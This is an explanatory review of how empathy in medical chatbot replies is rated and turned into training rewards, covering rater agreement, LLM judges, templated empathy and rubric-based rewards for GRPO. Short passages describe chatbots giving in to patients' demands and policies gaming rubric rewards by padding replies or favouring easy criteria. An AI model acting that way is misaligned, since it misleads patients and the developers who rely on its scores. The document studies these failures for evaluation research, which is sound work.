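Suppose two raters score ten replies for Explorations, and each gives four 0s, two 1s and four 2s. They agree on eight replies and are one step apart on the other two, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $D_o$ is 2/10, or 0.2. If they assigned these scores at random, they would be one step apart 32% of the time and two steps apart another 32%. $D_e$ is therefore 0.32 × 1 + 0.32 × 4, or 1.6, and kappa is 1 − 0.2/1.6, or about 0.88.

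If the two disagreements are each a 0 against a 2 instead, the raters still agree on eight replies out of ten. But the squared differences now add up to 8, so $D_o$ rises to 0.8 and kappa falls to 0.5.

The third case matters most for a polished chatbot. Each rater gives nine 2s and one 1, but they give the 1 to different replies. They again agree on eight out of ten, so $D_o$ is 0.2. Chance alone would produce a disagreement of 0.18, so kappa is −0.11. The raters agree that the replies are good but disagree about which one is worse.

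### Experts, crowdworkers and language models

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three kinds of rater on 200 text conversations. In each, one side describes a personal problem and a human tries to be supportive. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, and each dataset came with its own framework of questions:

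- EPITOME has the three scales described above, applied here to posts from mental health forums on Reddit.
- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on empathy, relevance and fluency.
- Perceived Empathy has nine. Six are about how the reply would make the person feel (understood, validated, cared for and so on), and the others cover emotional support, practical advice and effort.
- Lend an Ear, which the researchers introduced themselves, has six. Three describe good listening and three describe faults: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the other person's emotions.

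Three experts answered all 21 questions for the relevant conversations, giving 3,150 ratings. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three are co-authors of the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions, using a prompt that included guidance on empathic listening and three examples scored by experts. The 2,844 crowdworker ratings came mostly from the original datasets.

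The median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Between Gemini, which the main analysis used, and the experts it was 0.60. Between crowdworkers and experts it was only 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its question-by-question results support 0.33.)

Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another individual expert, but they compared Gemini, the LLM judge, with the median of all three. A median is easier to match because it smooths out one person's odd scores, so the judge's 0.60 against the experts' 0.58 doesn't show that it is better than an expert. It is safer to conclude that the judge gave roughly the scores a small panel of experts would have given.

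The crowdworkers mostly erred by scoring too high, giving higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged elaboration and one thought it demonstrated understanding. The crowdworkers who rated EPITOME had up to an hour of training, but neither that nor averaging several crowdworkers' scores closed the gap. This matters because preference data for reward models often come from people with no special training in communication.

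### Raters agree on what they can point to

The averages hide large differences between questions.

| Question | Expert with expert | LLM judge with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging Elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing Emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating Understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
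| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agree well on whether a reply contains advice or a question that invites the person to say more, but much less on whether it shows understanding. A rater can point to a question in the text, but to judge understanding they must decide what the other person meant, and the transcript may support more than one interpretation. The LLM judge matched the expert median well on both understanding questions, but the median of three experts who disagree is an unreliable standard.

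A developer who kept only the reliable criteria would reward questions and advice but leave out understanding, because it is hard to grade. A policy can ask questions and give advice without using anything the patient said.

The low figures can probably improve. On Interpretations, two of the three experts agreed with each other fairly well (0.62), and the third agreed with neither (0.26 and 0.29). It seems more likely that one expert read the scale differently than that nobody can judge this quality. The experts also rated without the practice rounds that communication researchers normally use to settle what a scale means, so Kumar and colleagues treat their agreement as a lower bound. They also cite trained raters who used another coding scheme and reached 0.73 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

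Another remedy is to write items that raters can check against something specific in the reply, like the rubric item on the life-expectancy figure of 35. An item such as "Does the reply demonstrate understanding?" leaves much more to the rater's judgment.

Dismissing Emotions is a different problem because the experts agreed moderately, so there was something to detect, but Gemini barely detected it. GPT-4o and Claude did no better under either of two prompting methods. If an LLM judge does the grading, a training penalty for dismissive replies may rarely be applied when it should be. Newer models may do better, but a good average across the other questions would not show whether they do.

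### Agreement is not validity

Two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong about what they are measuring. If both give a point whenever a reply includes "I'm so sorry you're going through this", their kappa will be high, but the score will only measure whether the phrase appears.

Kumar and colleagues could partly check this, because the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies on six of the Perceived Empathy questions. The experts agreed well with each other but poorly with these recipients, with a median kappa of only 0.11, while the less reliable crowdworkers reached 0.33. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may resemble each other only because both give generous scores. That is plausible, since the recipients mostly used the top three points of a seven-point scale, but it doesn't show that the experts were right. *A prospective clinical feasibility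 study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a clinic, where physicians rated AMIE's empathy and understanding of concerns higher than patients did.

Patients' ratings are not enough by themselves, because a patient can be pleased with a reply that missed something important. This is another reason to use different judges for different qualities.

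Overlapping questions create a separate problem. Statisticians measure overlap with the variance inflation factor, or VIF:

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

$R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in question $j$ that the other questions predict. If they predict 90% of it, the variance inflation factor (VIF) is 10. In the experts' ratings, all three Empathetic Dialogues questions and eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions had a VIF above 10. A developer who already has the scores for "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" learns very little from the score for "cared for".

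Experts agreed fairly well (0.60) on whether a reply would make the person feel *understood*, despite the low figures for understanding. If that score moves with nearly all the others, the experts may have been agreeing on a general impression of the reply. A reward that adds up the scores for all nine questions would then count that impression many times while appearing to cover nine qualities.

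### LLM judges on clinical dialogue

Kumar and colleagues' conversations were about personal troubles, such as loneliness and problems at work. Their prompt told the LLM judges that the main goal is to make a hurting person feel seen and heard, "not to instantly fix the problem", and Lend an Ear treats unsolicited advice as a fault. A developer who reused that prompt for a medical chatbot would risk marking down responsive action, such as giving a man with crushing chest pain advice he needs but didn't ask for. The supporters in all four samples were also human, and a judge that can distinguish clumsy human replies from kind ones may not be able to distinguish between fluent chatbot replies.

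Several 2026 studies test LLM judges on clinical conversations, and the pattern of reliable judgements about visible acts mostly holds. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges decide whether a chatbot had given in to a patient's demand in 95 simulated emergency consultations. This is a yes-or-no judgement about a visible act, and the physicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94 and with the panel at 0.94 or 0.96.

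*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with human examiners on exam checklists, using the intraclass correlation (ICC), another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The ICC was 0.41 across 67 recorded dialogues, but 0.85 for the exam stations that involved only talking to a patient, with no documents. When human raters scored 12 dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence, their agreement was close to zero. The judge's coherence scores correlated at 0.76 with the human average, but this means little because the human raters didn't agree with each other.

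LLM judges agree fairly well with human raters on empathy itself. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) tried several models as judges on three dimensions of clinical communication. The best correlations with the average human rating were 0.80 for "Empower", 0.70 for "Empathy" and 0.60 for "Explicit". GPT-5.4, the judge the researchers chose, reached an ICC of 0.75 with the human consensus. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, found moderate to strong correlations between an LLM judge and crowdworkers for most of the chatbots it tested, but not for OpenAI's. Agreement with crowdworkers is weaker evidence that a judge is reliable, given how crowdworkers did in the earlier comparison.

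*AI Consilium* (2026) argues that developers should validate a judge against physicians on each criterion separately. It cites work by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges helped only a little. The failure on Dismissing Emotions also supports this advice.

The most awkward result for training comes from *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. Physicians and the LLM judge gave most conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5, so they agreed closely on the overall level of quality. But the physicians' rankings of the conversations correlated at 0.50 for responsiveness, 0.43 for naturalness and near zero for clarity and clinical relevance. The judge did about as well as the physicians, but this means little for clarity and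 clinical relevance because the physicians barely agreed with each other on those rankings.

GRPO scores each reply only against the others to the same message, so agreement on the absolute level of the scores doesn't matter. The order of the replies does matter, and because they all come from the same policy, they will often be closer in quality than the conversations that the physicians failed to rank. To test whether a judge is good enough for training, a developer should therefore have several clinicians rank groups of the policy's own replies, one criterion at a time, and compare the judge's rankings with theirs.

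## What high empathy ratings of chatbot replies reflect

Showing people a reply and asking how empathic it seems is simpler than using any of these instruments, and it measures perceived empathy. Such ratings cost little and need no trained coders, so a developer could fit a reward model to thousands of them. Chatbots already score well, often better than physicians. Before using the ratings as a reward, though, a developer would want to know what leads readers to give high scores.

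### The 2023 forum study

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions that physicians had answered on the AskDocs forum and had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answer them too. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing who had written them, giving each a single score from 1 to 5 for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), a review of this and later studies, reports that 45.1% of the chatbot's replies scored 4 or more, against 4.6% of the physicians'. The clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of their evaluations.

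With a single score, each rater has to decide what empathy includes. One clinician might give a 5 for a gentle tone and another for a thorough explanation. The chatbot's replies were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words against 52. A volunteer answering strangers on a forum has little reason to write 200 words, so part of the gap may come from the setting. The people who had posted the questions did not rate the replies.

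### What the reviews found

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, gathered 15 such comparisons from 2023 and 2024, including the forum study. In 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the humans. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. Because the studies used different scales, the reviewers converted each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD), which expresses the gap in standard deviations:

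$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{chatbot}} - \text{mean}_{\text{human}}}{\text{SD}}$$

Howcroft and colleagues found a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.87 in favor of chatbots (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20) across the 13 studies they could pool, all of versions of ChatGPT. They describe this gap as roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen chatbot reply is rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one with probability $\Phi(0.87/\sqrt{2})$, or about 73%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

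The SMDs behind that average ranged from −0.99 for dermatology questions to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints, where the human writers were patient relations officers. The reviewers put heterogeneity at 97%, which means that nearly all of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a new comparison to come out near 0.87.

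Only one of the 15 studies used a validated instrument. People with multiple sclerosis used the CARE questionnaire to rate answers from neurologists and from ChatGPT. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50 (SMD 0.15), the smallest result in the chatbot's favour in the pool. One study can't establish that validated scales shrink the gap, since these neurologists may have written better answers than the clinicians in other studies. CARE also includes items such as letting patients tell their story, which is hard to judge from a written answer to somebody else's question.

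Richter and colleagues published the newer review in July 2026, but their search ended in March 2025, so the evidence still concerns GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries. They report a pooled SMD of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60) from four studies, three of which Howcroft and colleagues had already pooled. This figure looks too high. Howcroft and colleagues give SMDs of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for those three studies, and the fourth found almost no difference, so the unweighted average of the four is about 0.6.

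In the fourth study, by Yan and colleagues, raters scored the empathy of answers to questions about inflammatory bowel disease, giving ChatGPT 3.98 out of 5 and gastroenterologists 3.95. But when the material came from consultations with several turns, they rated ChatGPT as less empathetic than the physicians. Richter and colleagues repeat the suggestion that ChatGPT may miss emotional cues that develop over an exchange.

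The studies in both reviews mostly share three weaknesses. They usually measured empathy with a single item written for the study, and they looked only at text. In the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, none of the raters had asked the question themselves, though some were patients with the same illness. The choice of rater could also change the result. In a study of lupus questions in two languages, patients rated ChatGPT's English answers 1.32 points higher than rheumatologists' answers on a ten-point scale, while rheumatologists rating the same answers saw no significant difference. In Chinese, rheumatologists favoured ChatGPT's answers and patients saw no significant difference. A reward model fitted to patients' ratings would therefore learn something different from one fitted to rheumatologists' ratings.

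High empathy ratings also partly reflect the length of replies. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, medical students rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic overall than the clinicians', but its brief replies did not score significantly higher than theirs. The study had too few questions to prove that brief replies are no better. Howcroft and colleagues note that the forum study also found higher ratings for longer replies.

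Empathy ratings are also poor evidence that a reply is useful or safe. Richter and colleagues describe a study of questions from autistic people in China in which ChatGPT scored higher for empathy, but physicians scored slightly higher for usefulness and evaluators preferred the physicians' answers more often (46.9% against 34.9%). In a German study by Armbruster and colleagues, physicians marked a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but patients did not notice the potential harm and rated the same answers highly. The physicians did, however, find more harmful advice in the human experts' answers than in ChatGPT's.

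### Who wrote the reply, and who readers think wrote it

Ruben and colleagues reused the forum replies to separate the effect of the text from the effect of its supposed author. They randomly selected 65 of the 195 questions and recruited participants online in the United States. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who actually wrote it. They analysed data from 1,454 of the 2,484 recruits, excluding those who failed an attention check, couldn't identify the supposed author or couldn't summarise the question.

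Laypeople who imagined being the patient gave the chatbot's replies an average empathy rating of 3.25 and the physicians' 2.60, an effect size of d = 0.56. This figure isn't directly comparable with the meta-analysis's 0.87 because the two were calculated differently. Ruben and colleagues paired the two replies to each question, and their d matches the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences. Dividing by the ordinary standard deviation of the ratings would give about 0.83, close to the meta-analysis's result.

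Crossing the real author with the stated one gives four averages:

| Real author | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Naming a physician as the author raised the score by 0.35 for the chatbot's replies and by 0.25 for the physicians'. Changing the real author made a difference of about one point, whichever label readers saw. The text therefore mattered around three times as much as the label. (The overall means of 3.25 and 2.60 can't be averages of these cells, since both lie outside the range they would have to fall in, and the article doesn't explain why. The direction is the same either way.)

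The most useful comparison for a real service is between honestly labelled replies, because patients ought to know when a chatbot is answering. In that comparison, the chatbot's replies were still rated higher, at 3.30 to 2.58. This seems to conflict with Perry's argument that AI empathy loses its effect once people know it comes from an AI, but these participants were only imagining the patient's distress. In a study by Yin and colleagues, which Ruben and colleagues cite, people felt more heard by chatbot replies than by human ones until they learned that a chatbot had written them.

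The unequal group sizes may be a weakness. The two groups given the "chatbot" label had 246 and 230 people, while the two given the "physician" label had 503 and 475. If the original assignment was even, many more people failed the checks in the "chatbot" groups than in the "physician" groups, perhaps because they missed or forgot the label. Those who remained may have paid unusual attention to it.

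The label also affects the ratings a developer would collect as training data. If some raters believe a physician wrote a reply and others know a chatbot wrote it, they will score the same reply differently because of the label. The developer can prevent this by giving every rater the same accurate label.

Participants also rated quality, trust, liking and overall goodness, and all four followed the same pattern as empathy. The chatbot's replies may have been better in every way, or participants may have based all five ratings on one general impression, as the experts in Kumar and colleagues' comparison may have done. Ruben and colleagues did not check whether the replies were medically correct, so we can't tell from the high quality scores which explanation is right.

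### What coders found in the replies

To see what readers might be responding to, eleven trained student coders scored the same replies on 13 elements, from "not present" to "very present". Five or six coders scored each reply without knowing who had written it. The largest difference was in seeming hurried, where the physicians scored 2.42 out of 3 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot scored far higher for personalised or active listening (d = 1.57), collaborative language (1.56) and encouraging follow-up (1.44). Its advantage was smaller for the more sympathetic elements, validating feelings (0.79) and reassurance (0.44).

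However, length could explain most of these differences. A 200-word reply has room for more of almost everything, and a 50-word one looks hurried. The listening score also needs careful interpretation, because coders could credit a reply for restating details without using them.

Ruben and colleagues then grouped elements whose scores rose and fell together. The first group for the chatbot's replies, "relationship-oriented", combined active listening with validation, reassurance, praise for seeking help, non-judgmental language and psychosocial information. The second, "conscientious", combined an unhurried manner with collaborative language. The remaining groups, "guiding" and "technical", covered step-by-step directions and medical content.

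They used these groups to predict the empathy ratings in two regressions, one for the physicians' replies and one for the chatbot's. The groups explained 62% of the variance in ratings among the physicians' replies but only 22% among the chatbot's. For the chatbot's replies, the relationship-oriented and conscientious groups were the significant predictors, while directions and medical content were not significant.

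The gap between 62% and 22% is hard to interpret. The chatbot's replies may be too similar for their differences to explain much. This explanation doesn't fit validation, which varied more among the chatbot's replies than among the physicians', but it may fit hurry, which varied a lot among the physicians' replies and very little among the chatbot's. For physicians, hurry belonged to the relationship-oriented group. Perhaps readers rate curt replies much lower, and the chatbot rarely wrote one.

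The 22% is the more important figure for training, because an algorithm such as GRPO compares a chatbot's replies only with one another. Most of the variation in how empathic these replies seemed came from features the coders did not score, or from the noise of having about 11 readers per reply. A reward model would fit some of that unexplained variation without anyone knowing what it was.

In the relationship-oriented group, listening, reassurance and praise tended to occur in the same replies, so a reward model fitted to the ratings could reward praise when listening was the reason for the high ratings.

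Ruben and colleagues left replies that asked for more information out of these ratings. Raters judging a finished reply would have trouble crediting a question anyway, because the benefit of asking the woman with the dizzy spells whether the room spins comes after she answers, and raters never see that part of the conversation.

### A template for empathy

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines the order of the elements in a reply as well as the elements themselves. It covers emotional support, not medicine. In the first of two studies, 27 people with psychology degrees or similar training and three language models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) answered 101 Reddit posts about matters such as relationships, work and mental health. Readers who didn't know who had written each reply rated the human replies 3.71 out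 of 5 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20.

Three raters developed a list of ten tactics, and human coders marked which phrase in each reply used which tactic:

| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Expresses their own reaction, as in "I'm so sorry" |
| Validation | V | Treats the feeling as normal or reasonable |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings |
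| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's strength or ability |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers a different way to see the situation |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do |
| Information | I | Gives facts or resources |
| Self-disclosure | – | Shares a similar experience |
| Assistance | – | Offers personal help |
| Questioning | – | Asks about the person's feelings or situation |

Each reply then becomes a string of letters, and a regular expression can describe a pattern in the string. A regular expression is a compact notation that programmers use for searching text. The opening of the template is:

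`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The caret marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a question mark means "once or not at all", and a plus sign means "one or more times". A matching reply may start with an expression of emotion, must then include paraphrasing or validation, may add another expression of emotion or a note of encouragement, and must then include advice, information or more paraphrasing.

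One of GPT-4 Turbo's replies went to someone whose rage while playing a video game had led to self-harm. Its opening is coded XPVPXP, which matches like this:

- `X?` takes "I'm really sorry to hear that" (X).
- `[PV]+` takes a restatement of the rage (P), "It's understandable to" (V) and a mention of the person's passion for the game (P).
- `[XE]?` takes "but it's concerning that" (X).
- `[AIP]+` takes the restatement of the extreme reactions and the self-harm (P).

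The full template adds `[VXER]+[AIP]+` twice. In this reply, those parts match some encouragement, a numbered list of tips, a reminder that it is only a game, and more tips. The match covers 80.8% of the reply and ends shortly before the reply does.

The same reply includes every part of the template but doesn't ask how the person got hurt or whether they are safe now. It mentions the self-harm once, then recommends time limits, breathing exercises and jumping jacks. Its sixth recommendation is to seek professional help if the anger becomes too much.

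In the first study, the full template matched 83 to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human replies. In the model replies it matched, it covered 85 to 92% of the text. Because the researchers had built the template from the first study's replies, they tested it on a second set, in which newer versions of the three models answered 1,000 other posts. In that set, it matched 60 to 83% of the models' replies but only 6.4% of highly voted replies by Reddit users.

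The difference between chatbot and human replies is real but somewhat exaggerated. The template contains seven of the ten tactics in fairly loose groups, so a model can match it without following a rigid script. Replies often fail to match because they contain one of the other three tactics. Among the Reddit users, 68.2% shared a personal experience, which a chatbot can't honestly do. The labels in the second study are also less certain, because a language model assigned them and agreed only moderately with human coders on tactics such as validation and reappraisal.

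Questioning is another of the missing tactics, but the same explanation does not apply to it. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 5.9% of its replies, Llama in 10.9% and Qwen in about 1%. Part of the reason may be the prompt, which asked for one empathic response of 100 to 150 words and gave the models no chance to receive an answer. Readers still rated these replies highly, so the lack of questions evidently did little to lower the ratings.

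Gueorguieva and colleagues say they mean "templated" as a description of the replies, not a criticism. Readers like the replies, and the models may have learned that it works to show understanding first and then help. The replies also paraphrase each person's own story, so they aren't interchangeable. This defence is fair, because a physician who always takes a history before giving advice also follows a template, and people don't think worse of the consultation for it.

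But the study doesn't show that the template causes the high ratings. It compares the average ratings of human and model replies, which also differed in fluency and in the instructions their writers received. A more direct test would be whether the 40% of human replies that fit the template scored higher than the 60% that didn't. Gueorguieva and colleagues also acknowledge that using the same pattern everywhere implies some insensitivity to context, and they expect people to notice it after several interactions even if they miss it at first. Ruben and colleagues similarly suggest that readers may have liked the chatbot's phrases partly because physicians seldom use them. A developer can search for the template automatically, though a match alone doesn't mean that a reply is bad.

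### When people read many replies in a row

Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *MATE*, tested such replies in longer conversations, which weren't medical either. In the first of two studies, 29 Korean adults aged 19 to 28 chatted with GPT-4o through 33 prompts that moved from light topics to personal ones. The chatbot played a persona that shared things about itself at the same depth. Participants rated how close they felt to it after each of three stages of about 15 minutes, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

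Many participants found the replies generic. One said that the chatbot was "just picking keywords" from what they had written and responding with surface-level empathy. Another participant described becoming depressed while stuck at home during the pandemic and then having a difficult time off. The chatbot replied that they had been through a lot and that it was glad they were enjoying their club activities, then suggested moving on to the next question. Hong and colleagues point out that each reply contains the usual signs of empathy, and that participants noticed the problem only as the chatbot kept repeating the same validation. Some of the monotony must come from the format, since a chatbot working through a list of prompts will keep proposing the next one.

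Feelings of closeness nonetheless rose from stage to stage. Hong and colleagues attribute this to sharing personal things, which tends to create closeness by itself. A developer who tracked only the closeness score would have concluded that the replies were working.

In the second study, with 53 new participants, the chatbot criticised and rewrote each draft before sending it. It was instructed to sound more natural and to offer empathy only where the person's concern matched its persona. After the first stage, participants felt closer to it than those in the first study had (2.87 against 2.26 on a seven-point scale), but by the third stage the difference was no longer significant. Ratings taken only after the first stage would therefore have made the new prompt look successful. Among participants whose chatbot had a persona similar to their own, 10 of 16 found it too positive or agreeable,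 compared with 1 of 13 in the first study. One called it "almost too inhumanly positive". The prompt changed several things at once and the two studies had different participants, so the cause of these differences is uncertain.

Hong and colleagues also scored the second study's replies one at a time with a metric from the work that introduced EPITOME. The scores did not distinguish the 20 participants who described hollow or excessive empathy from the 9 who described a good experience. With so few people, only a large difference would have shown up. Even so, the result fits the interviews, where participants complained about repetition across replies.

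### What a reward trained on these ratings would learn

A reward model fitted to perceived-empathy ratings learns to predict a reader's impression of a single reply. On this evidence, it would favour replies that are long and unhurried, acknowledge the patient's feelings, restate their situation and sound collaborative. If a chatbot writes like the curt physicians on the forum, training on this reward would probably make it kinder and more thorough, and patients value both.

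The benefit shrinks once the policy already writes this way, as the models in these studies did. Its sampled replies will then mostly share the features that separated chatbots from physicians, so the reward ranks them by the remaining differences. These may be as small as an extra sentence of validation or another paragraph of tips, but GRPO can magnify them.

The reward would also do little to encourage questions, because raters judge the reply before the patient has answered. It wouldn't reliably penalise bad advice, given that patients in Armbruster's study rated potentially harmful answers highly. Unless raters saw the whole conversation, a phrase would also receive the same reward the tenth time it appeared as the first.

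The woman who skips her blood pressure tablets could receive a reply that dwells on her fright and then suggests a pill box, or one that briskly tells her to ring the prescriber. A rater with no medical training could easily prefer the first, even though it leaves her taking tablets that may have made her fall. If enough raters agreed, the chatbot would learn to write that reply.

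## Turning several qualities into one reward

Scoring listening, understanding, responsive action and warmth separately keeps each rater from deciding privately how much kindness counts relative to useful advice. But GRPO needs one number per reply, so the developer must choose a rule for combining the scores. That rule determines whether enough warmth can make up for advice that doesn't fit the patient.

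### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of about 5,000 health conversations, gives every conversation its own rubric. Some criteria carry positive points for things a good reply should include, and others carry negative points for things it should avoid. An LLM judge decides which criteria the reply meets. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score is then

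$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

Negative points lower the numerator but don't count toward the denominator. A reply that meets every positive criterion and avoids every fault scores 1, and a reply that mostly commits faults can score below zero.

HealthBench also reports results by theme and by axis. Themes group conversations by the task they pose, such as communication or context seeking (asking for missing information). Axes group results by the skill involved: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. No theme or axis is called empathy, and listening falls partly under the context seeking theme and partly under the context awareness axis.

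A high score for communication quality is weak evidence that the rest of a reply is good. Lai and colleagues tested their chatbot, Doctor-R1, on 500 ordinary HealthBench cases and 300 hard ones. Its average score dropped from 36.29 out of 100 on the ordinary cases to 18.73 on the hard ones, while its communication quality score barely changed (64.15 to 63.86). GPT-5 showed the same pattern. If a developer adds communication quality to a reward, a policy can therefore be rewarded for it even in cases where it fails the patient.

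### Three criteria for the coarctation message

Here is how a small rubric for the coarctation patient might look, with invented points:

| Quality | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | Asks whether any check-up before 18 compared blood pressure in the arm and the leg | +5 |
| Understanding | Identifies the life-expectancy figure of 35 as the source of the fear | +8 |
| Responsive action | Says whether someone who starts treatment at 28 has reason for optimism | +7 |
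| (Fault) | Tells the writer to see a cardiologist, as if they didn't have one | −4 |

The positive points add up to 20. The physician's reply asks no questions, but it explains the figure of 35 and calls the chances optimistic, so it scores 15/20, or 0.75. ChatGPT's reply asks no questions, doesn't mention the figure, and says of the outlook only that it depends on severity, age and general health. It also recommends a cardiologist, so a strict judge would give it −4/20, or −0.2. A lenient judge who accepted the sentence about the outlook would give it 0.15.

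Under this rubric, the strict judge would score a reply consisting only of "I'm so sorry you're going through this" at 0, higher than ChatGPT's reply, which at least explains that surgeons can repair the artery. Adding criteria, including some for basic medical content, would fix this. The listening criterion is also narrow because it gives no credit for other good questions. Rewording it as "Asks a question whose answer would change the advice" would cover more questions but leave more to the judge's discretion.

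*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also uses a variant of the formula that turns each fault into credit for avoiding it. In this example, the total becomes 24, the physician gets 19/24 (0.79), ChatGPT gets 0, and the single sentence of sympathy gets 4/24 (0.17) for avoiding the faults. The same replies score higher under the variant, which matters when comparing published figures. The variant makes no difference to GRPO, because for any one message it shifts all the scores by the same amount and shrinks them by the same factor, and the advantage formula removes both changes.

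### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers increasingly use such scores to train a chatbot as well as to test it, an approach often called "rubrics as rewards". Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, give the usual formula, a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight.

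Lan and colleagues object that a policy can raise this average by improving on easy criteria, such as completeness, while neglecting harder ones, such as accuracy. They propose training on one axis at a time instead. They trained four models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. All four had slightly higher final scores when trained on one axis at a time than when trained on the average. The smallest model scored 0.576 rather than 0.556, and the largest 0.788 rather than 0.762.

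Their explanation for the gains is that averaging shrinks the differences between replies' scores. The average of five equally weighted, uncorrelated scores with the same variance $\sigma^2$ has a variance of $\sigma^2/5$. In a check on sampled replies, the combined reward had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate axes. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so shrinking all the differences by the same factor would leave the advantages unchanged. A better explanation may be that averaging hides which qualities each reply is better at.

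Training on one axis at a time is also risky in medicine because accuracy can slip while the policy trains only on communication quality. The reward doesn't measure accuracy during that stage, so only the penalty for drifting from the original model limits the decline. Lan and colleagues found that the order of the axes affected the results, so a developer would need to check which earlier gains the last stage had undone.

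Writing a rubric for every message is also expensive. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaces these rubrics with general criteria that developers can reuse. On several health benchmarks, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on rubrics people wrote for each case. The drawback for empathy is that a reusable criterion can cover whether the reply addresses the patient's main fear but can't include the figure of 35, so the judge has to work out what the fear is. Experts agree much less on such judgements than on whether a reply contains a question.

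*RubricsTree* (2026) trains on the HealthBench criteria that physicians strongly agreed about, such as emergency referral and avoiding unsafe advice. This should make the reward more consistent, but criteria about what a patient means or fears are among the most likely to be left out.

*MetaRubric* (October 2026) adapts its rubrics during training and keeps the hard HealthBench cases for testing. It ran each configuration only once, so its results don't show how much they vary between runs.

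Most HealthBench criteria also reward a reply for including something. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that 76.1% do this, while 22.5% reward leaving something out. A longer reply has more chances to satisfy the first kind, so a policy can increase its reward by adding material. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes "protocol-level rubrics" to reduce reward hacking in this kind of training.

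### Doctor-R1's penalties and weights

Lai and colleagues don't rely on an average alone. After every turn in a simulated consultation, their judge scores Doctor-R1 from −5 to +5 on eight qualities. The scores $S_i$ then pass through three rules in order:

$$R_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if } S_{\text{safety}} < 0 \\ -0.75 & \text{else if } S_{\text{reasoning}} < 0 \text{ or } S_{\text{accuracy}} < 0 \\ \dfrac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{5 \sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

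An unsafe reply therefore gets the lowest possible reward however kind it is. The weights apply only to replies that avoid both penalties:

| Quality | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 | 16% |
| Reasoning | 1.0 | 16% |
| Medical accuracy | 1.0 | 16% |
| Information gathering | 0.8 | 13% |
| Faithfulness to a reference doctor's reply | 0.7 | 11% |
| Completeness | 0.7 | 11% |
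| Empathy and clarity | 0.5 | 8% |
| Humility | 0.5 | 8% |

The separate reward for the final diagnosis comes at the end of the consultation.

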